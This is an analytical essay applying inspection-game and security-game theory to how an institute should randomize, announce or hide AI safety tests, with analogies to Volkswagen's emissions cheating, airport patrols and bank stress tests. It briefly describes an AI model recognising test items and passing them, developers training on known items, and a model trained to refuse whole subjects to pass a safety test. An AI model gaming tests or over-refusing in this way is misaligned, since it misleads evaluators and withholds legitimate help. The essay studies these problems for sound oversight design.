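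Repeating a test raises the chance of finding a fault if the evaluator makes a fresh draw each time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 data controls and notices a fault in a control 80% of the time. The auditor has a 32% chance of finding any particular fault in one audit, and a 69% chance over three. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends better detection rather than more auditors, and predicts that automated checks will improve detection at almost no extra cost. In its formula, however, checking 10% more controls raises the chance of finding a fault in one audit exactly as much as increasing the detection rate by 10%, so the better choice depends on which is cheaper.

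All these calculations assume that the inspectee can't tell which items the inspector will check. If a developer has trained its model to pass a known list, testing the model on that list again doesn't raise the chance of detection. Munich's ticket inspectors seem to have had a similar problem. In equilibrium, fines should have covered the cost of the inspectors, but the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests that one reason was that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away.

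### False alarms

An evaluator can also wrongly accuse a developer that has obeyed the rule. Statisticians treat this as a hypothesis test, in which the evaluator assumes that the developer has obeyed and raises an alarm only if the results would then be unlikely. The evaluator raises a false alarm with probability α and misses a violation with probability 1 − d. Using the same items, it can reduce one probability only by increasing the other.

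Suppose a properly maintained safeguard lets through one harmful request in 1,000, while a neglected one lets through one in 100. The institute sends 300 random harmful requests and has to decide how many failures justify an alarm. Let each false alarm cost the developer 4, the same as a real penalty, and cost the institute 10 in wasted investigation and lost trust. A developer that obeys now expects to lose 4pα, so violation stops paying at p = g / (d(g + b) − 4α). The violation rate becomes q = (c + 10α) / (dL + 10α). With the other numbers as before, the results are:

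| Failures that trigger an alarm | False alarms | Violations detected | Testing rate needed to deter | Equilibrium violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 26% | 95% | 27% | 17% |
| 2 or more | 3.7% | 80% | 26% | 8% |
| 3 or more | 0.4% | 58% | 35% | 9% |

The strictest rule catches almost every violation but has the highest violation rate, because false alarms hurt the institute so much that it is willing to test only when violations are common. In Avenhaus's version of the game, testing hurts the institute only when it raises a false alarm, and false alarms alone keep violations from disappearing.

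Medical and biological researchers usually set the false-alarm rate by convention. Avenhaus and Krieger argue that nuclear inspectors can't do this, because a false accusation has serious consequences for both the inspectors and the accused. The expected number of false accusations also grows with the number of tests. With the two-failure rule, an institute that tests 50 well-maintained safeguards should expect to wrongly accuse about two developers.

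A developer can also choose how badly to break the rule. If it lets the safeguard's failure rate rise only to three in 1,000, the two-failure rule will catch it just 23% of the time. An ordinary hypothesis test takes the size of the fault as given, but a developer can choose a fault that is hard to detect.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

The Volkswagen scandal shows how an inspectee can cheat when it can recognise the inspection. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested diesel cars in a laboratory, on a kind of treadmill, using standard driving cycles. Volkswagen and its subsidiaries sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 with software that detected the test and turned the pollution controls fully on, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, some of them emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The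 software checked the car's speed, steering wheel position and the air pressure, Daly and Krisher (2015) reported for the Associated Press in *EPA to change diesel tests to thwart VW-like cheating*.

In terms of the inspection game, d was close to zero, so choosing test dates at random or testing more cars in the laboratory would have made no difference. Heavy penalties also don't help much when detection is so unlikely. Volkswagen eventually agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and $1.5 billion in civil settlements. But if a company has only a 1% chance of getting caught, the penalty must be 99 times the gain before cheating stops being profitable.

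Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by testing the cars on real roads for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation. The EPA and California's regulator presented the findings to Volkswagen in May 2014. The company carried out a recall that achieved little. The threat of lost sales finally made it admit the cheating in September 2015, after both regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models.

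The EPA then changed its approach. In *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, a letter to manufacturers, Bunker (2015) told them to expect extra tests under conditions a car might meet in normal use. Manufacturers therefore know that an extra test may come and roughly what it will be like. The letter doesn't name the driving cycles, so they can't program a car for a particular sequence of speeds.

The letter cites an existing regulation, so the EPA didn't need new power to run such tests. Chris Grundler, an EPA official, told reporters that the agency had been testing heavy trucks on the road instead of cars because diesel cars produced less than 1% of the country's nitrogen oxide emissions. A small L in the formula has the same effect, since an inspector that loses little from a missed violation will test less and tolerate more violations.

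This case gives some support to people who favour secret AI tests, but the university's researchers didn't need secrecy or random draws. They tested the cars in ordinary use, so the software didn't detect a test. Undisclosed cycles became useful afterwards, because a manufacturer that knew the details of the new tests could have written software to recognise them too. Similarly, an AI model that guesses it is being tested could defeat a fresh draw of items if they all look like test items.

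### Who breaks the rule, and who pays

The inspection game fits AI best when the violator is a company that can lose money. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) applies it to "machine unlearning", in which an operator removes the influence of certain people's data from a trained model. The operator chooses how thoroughly to do this, and the auditor chooses how intensively to inspect. An operator caught doing too little pays a fine and has to remove the data properly, which may make the model less useful.

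A developer that games a safety test may face no such fine. If b is zero, the formula for the testing rate becomes 1/d, so an imperfect test can't deter gaming even if the institute tests every model. A developer that is caught loses what it gained by gaming the test, but is no worse off than if it hadn't tried. A voluntary testing scheme has this weakness unless exposure drives away the developer's customers or gives a government reason to delay the release.

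If an institute tests every major model before release, the testing rate p is already 1, so the developer's uncertainty has to come from which test items are drawn. Random timing is more useful after release, when a developer can change a model or its safeguards without telling anyone.

A model that breaks the rules can't pay a fine, so Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, treat training as the penalty. When an auditor catches a bad answer, training changes the model's weights so that similar answers become less likely, whether or not the model understands or fears the penalty. Their version of the game also has no stable outcome in which each side always makes the same choice, and heavier penalties for the model weaken the auditor's incentive to check. They tested the approach with a small coding model that could write a program or abstain,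 and an auditor model that tried to find a test the program would fail. A controller kept adjusting both models' rewards as they learned. Wrong programs fell from 62% of all responses to 29%, but stayed near 60% with fixed rewards. They ran each method only once, and on a separate set of coding problems the model abstained so often that it solved fewer of them than a version trained with a simple fixed reward.

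An outside institute normally tests a finished model without changing its weights, so random testing can detect bad behaviour but can't train it away. If the developer uses the results for further training, the institute needs a new random draw of tests to find out whether the model has improved.

Accidental contamination isn't an inspection game, because nobody decides to break a rule. Avenhaus and Krieger likewise exclude quality control from their subject, since a factory's defects don't depend on the inspector's plans. The evaluator then only has to estimate the violation rate q, which its testing doesn't affect. If 10% of models are contaminated and the other numbers are unchanged, a test saves 1.6 on average and costs 1, so the institute should test every model. If 5% are contaminated, a test saves only 0.8, which is less than it costs. The evaluator still needs to draw items at random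 to get a fair sample, but it has no reason to be unpredictable about which models it tests.

However, a developer decides how much to spend on filtering its training data. Any money it saves by filtering carelessly is a gain g, and the threat of a test can make careful filtering worthwhile. For this to work, the penalty has to apply whether or not the contamination was intentional. An institute that has to prove intent will rarely be able to impose a penalty, and developers will have less reason to look for test questions in their own data.

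## Security games: hide the draw, but announce the odds?

In the inspection game, the institute tests a quarter of all models, and developers still break the rule about 6% of the time. The institute can do better by announcing its testing rate in advance and binding itself to follow it, which is called commitment. It keeps each draw secret, so a developer knows the odds of a test but not whether its own model will be tested.

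### Announcing a testing rate

With the earlier numbers, a test costs the institute 1, a missed violation costs it 20, and a testing rate of 25% leaves a developer with nothing to gain or lose by breaking the rule. So let the institute announce 26%. A violation now brings the developer −0.04 on average, and it obeys. The institute's average cost per model depends on what developers know:

| Policy | What developers do | Cost per model |
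|---|---|---|
| Test 25%, reveal neither the rate nor the draw | Break the rule 6% of the time | 1.25 |
| Test 26%, announce the rate but hide the draw | Obey | 0.26 |
| Test 26%, announce which models | Obey only if picked | 15.06 |
| Test every model | Obey | 1.00 |

Von Stengel extends Maschler's analysis of this advantage to inspectees who plan several violations. The inspector commits to the same odds it would have used without an announcement. Only the inspectee's behaviour changes: it complies instead of randomizing between complying and violating. The inspectee's expected payoff stays the same, so the inspector gets the whole benefit.

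The commitment has to be binding. An institute whose tests find nothing is tempted to stop testing and save the 0.26, and developers who expect it to stop will go back to breaking the rule.

Commitment achieves much less if the party being inspected can tell when the inspections have run out. If Dresher's customs inspector commits to her schedule, the smuggler obeys the law until she has used her one inspection of the year, then smuggles safely. He gets no chance to do so only if she saves the inspection for December, which happens 2 times in 13. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead fix an overall frequency of inspections and use a public randomizing device. With a separate draw every month, no month is safe for the smuggler, although the inspector would need to inspect about half of them to deter him. An institute with money for ten tests a year has the same reason not to let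 developers know when the money has run out.

Inspectors can announce more than a rate. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) describes a principle that several international safeguards systems follow, in which the inspector tells the inspectee the whole procedure, including which measurements will raise an alarm. In the model, the inspectee then plans the theft least likely to raise one, so the inspector chooses the procedure under which the best-planned theft is least likely to succeed. An evaluator could likewise publish its pass mark, provided it chose the mark with a well-informed opponent in mind.

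### Dividing tests between hazards

An institute that worries about several hazards also has to decide which ones to test for. Computer scientists model this problem as a security game, in which a defender has too few resources to cover every target and an attacker chooses one to attack. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) defines these games so that covering a target always helps the defender and hurts an attacker who chooses it, but one side's gain needn't equal the other's loss.

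An institute might have two hazards to test for but only one test slot. A developer gains 3 by neglecting its safeguard against the larger hazard, or 1 by neglecting its safeguard against the smaller, but gains nothing if the institute tests the neglected safeguard. If the institute tests the larger hazard with probability x, the developer can expect 3(1 − x) from neglecting the larger and x from neglecting the smaller. It will choose whichever is greater, so the institute should make them equal by setting x = 0.75.

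| Chance of testing the larger hazard | Gain from neglecting the larger | Gain from neglecting the smaller | Developer's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Testing the two hazards equally often is worse than not randomizing. The institute has to weight the odds by the stakes, which may leave some hazards untested. It should ignore a third hazard worth 0.5, for example, because the developer can already expect 0.75 elsewhere. The odds should be more uneven when tests are less reliable. If a test caught only 80% of violations, the institute should test the larger hazard 87.5% of the time, and the developer could expect 0.9.

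Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the defender's equilibrium strategies are exactly the ones that minimize the attacker's best payoff, however much the defender would lose from each attack. An institute, as the defender, therefore needs to estimate what a developer would save or earn by neglecting each safeguard, which may be quite different from the harm to the public. For accidental faults, the institute should instead weight its tests by how likely and how harmful each fault is.

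An evaluator who draws items from a pool with equal probability has also chosen how to weight the topics, perhaps without noticing. If 900 of 1,000 exercises concern websites, so will 90% of the tests, even if there are so many only because they were easier to write.

The Los Angeles airport police were the first well-known users of a security game. Pita, Jain and colleagues built them a program called ARMOR, described in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (2009). It has chosen the roads for vehicle checkpoints since August 2007 and the terminals for dog patrols since that November. The police had asked for random schedules because they couldn't cover everything and an attacker could learn a fixed routine. ARMOR calculates the best odds, giving more weight to places where an attack would kill people than to places where it would only cause financial loss, and then draws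 each schedule at random from those odds. It also accounts for adversaries with different aims, from terrorists to petty criminals.

The police reacted very favourably to a six-month trial. Their reaction is weak evidence of deterrence, since attacks on any one airport are so rare that six months without one would be likely anyway. Pita and colleagues claim only that the schedules make the best use of the available officers and dogs if the estimated payoffs are right.

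### If the developer can't see the odds

ARMOR's calculations assume that the adversary knows the odds but not the day's draw. An adversary can learn the odds by watching the airport for long enough. An AI developer can't learn them this way, because an institute tests few models and does so in private. The institute may therefore be unsure whether to use the odds that are best against an opponent who knows them or against one who doesn't.

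Korzhyk and colleagues show that in many security games, the defender can use the same strategy whether or not the attacker knows the odds. This holds when any resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. The best strategy to commit to is then also an equilibrium strategy when the attacker can't observe the odds. The airport meets the condition because each patrol covers a single target. Air marshals don't, because a marshal who flies out on one plane has to fly back on another.

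Korzhyk and colleagues illustrate the problem with a defender who can cover targets 1 and 2 only as a pair, and who would much rather have the attacker choose target 1. If the attacker can see the odds, she covers the pair only half the time, because more coverage would drive him to target 2. If he can't see them, covering the pair less often can't influence his choice, so she covers it all the time. But when the researchers generated games that broke the condition, the strategies for visible and hidden odds rarely conflicted. An AI evaluator will usually meet the condition, since it can leave out part of a set of tests.

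The result is less reliable when the attacker can hit several targets at once, as a developer can by neglecting several safeguards. In the example with two hazards, testing the larger one 75% of the time leaves an expected gain of 0.75 on each, so a developer that neglects both can expect 1.5. The institute would then do better to test the larger hazard every time instead of randomizing, which limits the developer's gain to 1. Randomizing helps again if the penalty for one violation cancels the gains from all of them, for instance because the government blocks the model's release. A developer that neglected both safeguards would then gain nothing, since the institute always tests one of them. It would do best to neglect only one, and the 75% rule would again limit its expected gain to 0.75.

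Announcing the odds makes the developer's calculation easier, even when the best odds are the same either way. As Korzhyk and colleagues point out, an attacker who can't observe the odds has to work them out from the defender's payoffs, which he may not know. A developer that underestimates how much an institute cares about a hazard may expect too few tests and break the rule. If the institute publishes the odds, the developer needs to know only its own gains and losses.

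These arguments are about the odds of testing each model or hazard, not the test items. A checkpoint works just as well on a driver who knew there was a 25% chance of meeting one. But if an institute publishes a small pool of test items, a developer can train on them, which lowers the detection probability that all these games treat as fixed. The theory therefore gives an institute a strong reason to hide the draw, and usually a reason to announce how often it tests and how it divides its tests between hazards. Whether it should also hide the pool depends on how easily a developer could train on it.

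### When secrecy about defences pays

Most theoretical work on defence against terrorism also favours openness. According to *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005), even a defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants does better by allocating resources publicly than secretly. A visible defence steers the attacker away from the targets the defender most wants to protect.

Zhuang and Bier (2011), in *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation*, looked for cases where a defender does better by hiding her defences or lying about them than by disclosing them truthfully. Truthful disclosure is always best if the attacker already knows everything else about her and disclosure costs no more than secrecy or deception. Secrecy or deception can be better if she has other private information, such as how effective her defences are or how valuable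 her property is.

Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010), in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game*, worked through examples with two rounds. In each round, the defender pays either for short-term measures such as police patrols or for equipment that keeps some of its value in the next round. Telling the truth about her choice is free, silence costs 1 and a lie costs 2. In one example, the attacker believes that there is a 90% chance that the defender's patrols are weak and a 10% chance that they are strong. The results depend on how much an attack costs him:

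- At a cost of 2 he always attacks, and at 8 he never does. Neither kind of defender gains by hiding anything.
- At a cost of 4, the strong defender pays to stay silent in the first round and the weak one tells the truth. The attacker learns from the silence that he is facing the strong defender, and leaves her alone in the second round.
- At a cost of 6, the weak defender copies the silence a third of the time, and the attacker can no longer be sure what it means.

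In another example, one kind of defender finds patrols politically damaging and benefits from lying about them. She buys equipment but claims to be running patrols, which deters the attacker. She can keep this up for both rounds only if he never finds out what she really did.

Zhuang and colleagues describe such results as relatively rare in their model, and much rarer than secrecy is in practice. They suspect that game theory models players as too rational. They also mainly considered defenders who don't randomize, and expect secrecy to help more often when defenders do. But they acknowledge that their calculations leave out the credibility a defender might later lose by lying.

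The closest equivalent in AI testing is an institute whose tests may be good or bad. If developers know that its tests catch only 10% of violations, it can't deter them even by testing every model, because deterrence in the earlier example takes at least a 20% chance of being caught. But if they think its tests are equally likely to catch 80% or 10%, they expect them to catch 45% on average, and testing 45% of models is enough. Secrecy about test quality therefore helps a weak institute but hurts a strong one, which could deter developers by testing only 25% of models if they knew how good its tests were. A strong institute therefore has a reason to publish evidence of its quality, and developers may then take another institute's silence as a sign of weakness, the reverse of what silence meant in the example with patrols.

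Published odds can also reveal where defences are weak. Zhuang and colleagues describe a model by Powell in which a defender ignores differences in vulnerability when she divides her resources, so that the attacker can't infer those differences from her choices. If an institute announces that it will spend most of its tests on one safeguard, criminals may conclude that it is the one to attack. The institute could instead tell developers the exact odds and give the public only a rough version.

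Guo, An and colleagues, in *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, consider police who protect three districts and hide how many patrols they have. They have one patrol on half of all days and two on the others. An attack on an unpatrolled district costs them 12 in district A or B and 2 in district C, and the attacker gains the same amount. With one patrol, they cover A and B half the time each and lose 6 on average. If they reveal that they have two, they do best to cover A and B with probability 7/8 each and C with probability 1/4, and they lose 1.5 on average. If they instead put the second patrol in plain clothes, the attacker can't tell how many patrols are out. He still attacks A or B, and on two-patrol days the police cover both and lose nothing.

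Secrecy reduces the average loss from 3.75 to 3. But the attacker already knows that the two kinds of day are equally common, and the police hide only which kind it is today. The police would do just as well if they announced that A and B each have a patrol 75% of the time and kept each day's schedule secret. An institute whose capacity changes from month to month could likewise publish its average testing rate and keep its current staffing secret.

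Guo and colleagues prove that hiding resources is always at least as good as revealing them when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Outside such games, revealing them can be better. If the police gain 8 from catching an attacker in district C, they do better to reveal both patrols, because he then chooses C and they gain 0.5 on average. AI testing is also far from a pure conflict, since the institute and the developer both prefer obedience to a violation that gets caught. The attacker in the police example can't choose to obey, so the example omits the outcome an announcement is meant to produce.

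### Making an announced rate credible

An announced rate deters developers only if they believe the institute will follow it. An institute could announce 26%, test 15% and keep the savings. If its tests catch 80% of violations, its chance of catching one would be 12%, well below the 20% it needs.

Outsiders who only counted tests would have trouble noticing a shortfall. Suppose 50 models come out in a year. An institute that tests 26% of them will test six or fewer only about 1% of the time, so a count that low would be good grounds for suspicion. But an institute that tests 15% will have a count that low only 36% of the time, so it will probably get through the year without arousing suspicion, and a developer may release several models in that time.

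Checking how the institute chooses works better than counting its choices. Von Stengel imagines an inspector who spins a "roulette wheel" whose probabilities the inspectee can verify. An institute could number the models and use published national lottery results to choose which ones to test. It would have to wait until developers had submitted their final versions, because everyone would see the draw at the same time. An institute can also use cryptographic methods to prove afterwards that it fixed a secret draw in advance.

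Human discretion makes the odds harder to verify. Airport police can override ARMOR's schedule, for instance to account for a local constraint missing from the program, which warns them if the change might make the schedule worse. An institute will sometimes have good reasons to override its random schedule too, such as a tip about a particular model. Outsiders can still check the announced rate if the institute adds the tests it chooses to the random ones and reports them separately, but not if it cancels random tests to make room for them.

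A government can also reduce the institute's temptation to cheat by paying for the tests in advance with money that can't be spent on anything else. Skipping a test would then save the institute effort but no money. The institute could still save effort by running the promised number of tests with fewer items in each. Cutting a test from 300 items to 100 lowers the chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100 items from 95% to 63%, so the institute has to commit to the size of its tests as well as their number.

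## When announcing the test does more good than hiding it

An institute that announces the odds of each test but keeps secret which tests it will run can deter developers only if it can run enough of them. If it can't, each developer knows that a test is unlikely and neglects everything that might be tested. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, considers a city with the same problem. It has so few police that drivers will speed everywhere if they don't know where the police are. If the city announces the locations, drivers slow down at least on those roads.

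### Too few tests to deter

Suppose a road is Z miles long, and G police officers each watch one mile. Speeding is worth V per mile to a driver, and the fine is K. If the police hide, the chance of meeting an officer on any given mile is G/Z, so the expected fine is KG/Z. Drivers obey everywhere if this is at least V, and otherwise speed everywhere. If the city announces the locations, drivers obey on G miles, as long as the fine exceeds the gain, and speed on the rest. Announcing is therefore better than hiding when

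KG/Z < V < K.

Suppose an institute is worried about 100 hazards. A developer gains 1 for each safeguard it neglects but loses 10 if the institute tests that safeguard. With ten hidden tests chosen at random, the expected penalty for each neglected safeguard is 10 × 10/100 = 1, so the developer gains nothing from neglect. With five, the expected penalty is only 0.5, so the developer neglects all 100 safeguards. If the institute instead announces which five hazards it will test, the developer maintains the safeguards against those five.

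This is the inspection game's deterrence condition in different notation. Lazear's K includes the gain that a violator loses when caught, and he assumes that police catch every driver who speeds on the roads they patrol.

The institute can do better than naming its five tests by publishing a shortlist of N hazards and hiding which five it will test. The expected penalty for neglecting a hazard on the list is then 10 × 5/N, which is at least 1 for any list of up to 50. Lazear also considers this approach for policing, where the police announce a stretch of road longer than they can watch. On the July 4 weekend of 2004, for example, the California Highway Patrol announced that it would look for drunk drivers along 250 miles of Interstate 80, but drivers still didn't know where the officers would be.

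| Tests | Safeguards maintained if all 100 hazards are eligible and the draw is hidden | Safeguards maintained if the institute names the exact tests | Safeguards maintained with the best shortlist and a hidden draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 90 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 100 | 20 | 100 |

The developer is indifferent at exactly 50 hazards, so a cautious institute would list 49. If its tests caught only 80% of neglected safeguards, it could list at most 40.

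In this example, a poor institute should announce more than a rich one but still keep the draw secret. Naming the exact tests is best only when fixing a hazard costs the developer almost as much as the penalty. If each safeguard cost 8 to maintain instead of 1, five tests could protect a shortlist of only six.

The effort needed to learn usually varies from item to item. Lazear gives an example with 100 items of knowledge, a ten-question exam and a penalty of 0.5 for each question a student can't answer. The effort of learning an item lies between 0 and 1 on the same scale. If most items are close to 1, students learn an average of 2.5 items when they know the questions and 0.25 when they don't. If most are close to 0, they learn 7.5 items when they know the questions and 9.75 when they don't. Lazear thinks this explains why young children are told which ten words will be on Friday's spelling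 test, while graduate students get only a reading list or a subject area. For the same reason, an institute could keep tests of easy precautions in a large hidden pool and announce any test that a developer needs months of work to pass.

In Lazear's model, all items are equally important. If some hazards are much worse than others, the institute should put the worst on its shortlist. As with exact odds, the institute may want to show the shortlist to developers but not to the public.

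The case for announcing also depends on the developer facing a separate penalty for each failure. Suppose instead that a single failed test blocks the release of a model, and that this costs the developer more than 100. A developer that neglects all 100 safeguards saves 100 but is certain to fail, so it loses more than it saves. If it neglects only one, it saves 1 and has a 5% chance of failing, for an expected loss of more than 5. The same holds for any number in between, so five hidden tests are now enough to deter neglect of any safeguard. An institute with the power to stop a release may therefore not need a shortlist, provided that developers believe it would use that power over a single failure.

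An announced test is also a poor way to find out how developers behave when no one is checking. Lazear notes a similar conflict in tax collection. If auditors can check only five of 100 items, taxpayers who know which five will report those honestly, and the government collects 5. If taxpayers don't know, they cheat on everything and the government collects 50 in fines, so secrecy raises more money even though it deters no one. Likewise, if an institute could test only five of 100 safeguards, hidden tests would reveal five neglected safeguards and suggest that the other 95 are no better, whereas developers would pass announced tests and the institute would learn nothing about the rest. Lazear sets aside the use of tests to gather information, but that is their main use for many evaluators.

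### When fear of failing makes a bank too careful

Hidden tests can also deter good behaviour. Bank regulators run stress tests, which use a model to estimate how much money a bank would lose in a severe recession. A bank that knows the model can buy risky assets that the model wrongly rates as safe, but a bank that doesn't know it may avoid good investments for fear of failing the test. *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) analyses this trade-off.

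In their model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows how much the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only a rough estimate. The bank always wants to buy the risky asset, but society benefits only if the asset would hold enough of its value. The safe asset always passes the test. The risky asset passes if the regulator's estimate is above a pass mark. If it fails, the bank has to replace it with the safe asset and suffers a cost.

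Suppose that risky assets are either sound or unsound, and that the regulator's model gives each one a grade:

| | Grade A | Grade B | Grade C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound asset | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Unsound asset | 20% | 30% | 50% |

A bank gains 1 from holding a risky asset that passes and loses 3 if it fails, so it will buy only if the chance of passing is at least 75%. If the regulator accepts only grade A and keeps the grades secret, a sound asset has a 60% chance of passing and an unsound one has a 20% chance, so the bank buys neither. Society then loses the benefit of the sound assets.

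The regulator can fix this by making the test easier. If it also accepts grade B, a sound asset has a 90% chance of passing and an unsound one has a 50% chance. Without knowing the grades, the bank then buys only sound assets. If the regulator revealed the grades, the bank would buy every asset graded A or B, including half of the unsound ones. Leitner and Williams prove that full secrecy is always better than full disclosure if the regulator can set the pass mark freely.

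Some disclosure can still help if the bank is more willing to take risks. Suppose the gain from holding a risky asset rises to 4, so that the bank buys whenever the chance of passing is at least 43%. The easy test no longer stops it from buying unsound assets. The regulator can make the test harder again, but the harder test rejects 40% of the sound assets that the bank buys. The regulator could instead keep the easy test and reveal only whether an asset has an A. The bank will buy any asset with an A. Among assets without an A, a sound one has a 75% chance of passing (30 out of 40) and an unsound one has a 37.5% chance (30 out of 80), so the bank buys only the sound ones.

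| Policy | Sound assets the bank ends up holding | Unsound assets the bank ends up holding |
|---|---|---|
| Easy test, grades secret | 90% | 50% |
| Easy test, all grades revealed | 90% | 50% |
| Hard test, grades secret | 60% | 0% |
| Easy test, only As revealed | 90% | 20% |

If the two kinds of asset are equally common, revealing only the As is better than the hard test as long as the harm from an unsound asset is less than 1.5 times the good from a sound one. The regulator must also be able to commit to its disclosure rule. If it can't, Leitner and Williams suggest that the realistic choice may be between full secrecy and full disclosure.

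Full disclosure can work better than secrecy when a regulator has to use the same pass mark for very different banks. A test easy enough for a cautious bank may then do nothing to restrain a reckless one. Better information about the assets makes a secret test a more effective deterrent, but it also gives the regulator less reason to rely on what the bank knows.

An AI developer faces a similar decision when it chooses which borderline requests its model should answer. A question about how a toxin affects the body could come from a medical student or a poisoner. If an institute hides its rule for judging answers, and failing the test would badly hurt the developer, the developer may train the model to refuse the whole subject. The model then does very well on the safety test, but students, doctors and researchers lose useful answers, and the developer bears only part of that loss.

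The institute could apply Leitner and Williams's remedy by tolerating more borderline answers. It could also publish examples of answers it would definitely accept, which resembles revealing the As. Unlike the regulator in their bank model, where the safe asset always passes, the institute can also include legitimate requests in the hidden test and count a refusal as a failure, so that refusing everything is no longer safe.

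The comparison is weaker where the institute knows more than the developer. Leitner and Williams's regulator uses secrecy to make the bank act on what it knows better than the regulator does. A developer may know a great deal about its model but not which details would help someone build a weapon. A government institute with access to classified research may know this much better. A hidden test can't make a developer use knowledge it doesn't have, so the institute would do better to explain the danger to the developer and keep only the test items secret.

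### Gaming or improvement

In Lazear's model, students learn the material their teacher announces, whereas the bank in Leitner and Williams's model uses what it knows about the test to take more risk. Much of the disagreement about secrecy comes from this difference. Evaluators should want people to prepare if preparing improves what the test measures, but should want to make preparation pointless if it improves only the score.

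Computer scientists study the second situation under the name "strategic classification", in which people change their features to get a better decision from a rule. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, show that a rule may need to be random to avoid wasteful preparation. Suppose passing a test is worth $10 million to a developer, each extra point costs it $1 million, and the pass mark is 80. A developer with 75 points will spend $5 million to reach the mark. The institute could instead let the chance of passing rise by 9 percentage points for each point scored. An extra point would then be worth $900,000 and still cost $1 million, so no developer would pay for it.

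The institute has to commit to this rule in advance, because once the honest scores are in, it would rather use a sharp pass mark. It also has to accept that luck will decide some cases near the middle. The example assumes that the extra points are worthless. If a developer earns them by making its model safer, the gradual rule does harm, because it removes the reason to do that work.

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) examine what happens when people have to guess a decision-maker's rule from examples. They define the "price of opacity" as how much the decision-maker's errors increase when it hides the rule, and give conditions under which this price is positive. A bank, for example, might set a high bar for loans because it expects applicants to polish their applications. If it hides the bar, some applicants who would have repaid polish the wrong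 things, and the bank turns them down. An institute that raises its pass mark because it expects developers to prepare could likewise fail a safe model whose developer guessed wrong about what to prepare.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), discussed earlier, study an employer who chooses at random between two sets of scoring weights for an employee's two tasks. The employee knows better than the employer which task is easier. If he also knows the weights, he can concentrate on whichever task pays better for the effort and neglect the other, but if he doesn't know which will count more, he can protect himself by working on both. Leitner and Williams note that randomizing benefits the employer only under certain conditions. One is that the employee dislikes risk, since an employee who cares only about his average pay will ignore the uncertainty and do the easier task. Another is that the employer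 values balance, as an institute might if a model with one very good safeguard and one useless one is still dangerous.

Whether an AI evaluator does more good by announcing a test than by hiding it often depends on what it announces. In the example of the institute with five tests, suppose a developer can either fix a safeguard properly for 1 or train the model on the known test items for 0.1. If the institute publishes the items for five hazards, the developer spends 0.5 in total and all 100 safeguards remain weak. If the institute instead publishes a shortlist of 50 hazards and draws new items for whichever five it tests, the developer can't train on the items in advance and has a reason to maintain all 50 safeguards. Lazear's argument therefore supports announcing the subject of a test, but it supports publishing the items only if training on them is as good as fixing the hazard.

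Even training on a subject may improve a model less than the evaluator hoped. Lazear cites work by Koretz and others on school districts that switch standardized tests. Students do worse on the new test at first and improve over the years. If they then take the old test, they do worse on it than students did before the switch, although both tests cover the same kind of material. Koretz's example is a test that asks only about regular polygons. Lazear thinks students have at least learned about those. An institute that needs to know whether a model is safe can't settle for such partial learning, because an attacker will look for cases the test leaves out.

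An institute can measure how narrow the preparation was by comparing two sets of scores, as it would when checking for contamination. A test on hacking safeguards, for example, could include items of the expected kind and others that approach the same hazard differently.

When a test measures a dangerous ability, the institute may not want real improvement at all. A developer that trains a model on published hacking exercises may make it better at hacking. The score would then be accurate, but the test would have helped to make the model more dangerous.

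### The Federal Reserve publishes its models

The most important real-world dispute about secret tests concerns the US Federal Reserve's stress tests of large banks, which began in 2009. The Fed feeds a hypothetical recession and each bank's data into 21 models to project the bank's losses, income and capital over nine quarters. Capital is, roughly, the shareholders' money that can absorb losses before the bank fails. Since 2020, banks projected to lose more capital in the test have had to hold more of it at all times, which limits what they can pay shareholders.

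The Fed published the recession scenario every February and, from 2019, more information about how the models worked, including results for hypothetical loan portfolios, but it didn't reveal the full equations. Leitner and Williams quote Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, who argued in 2016 that banks with full knowledge of the models would arrange their portfolios to suit them and take risks where the models were weak. Randal Quarles, who succeeded him in charge of supervision, conceded in 2018 that more transparency carried some risk of this, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. Quarles thought examiners could catch it by watching how banks' portfolios changed.

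Banks complained that even a careful bank could fail unexpectedly. In December 2024, their trade associations sued the Fed, demanding that it publish its models and scenarios for comment. The Fed announced that month that it would do so. Fed governor Michael Barr opposed the change. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Barr (2025) said the banks wanted "the equivalent of handing out the questions to the test in advance".

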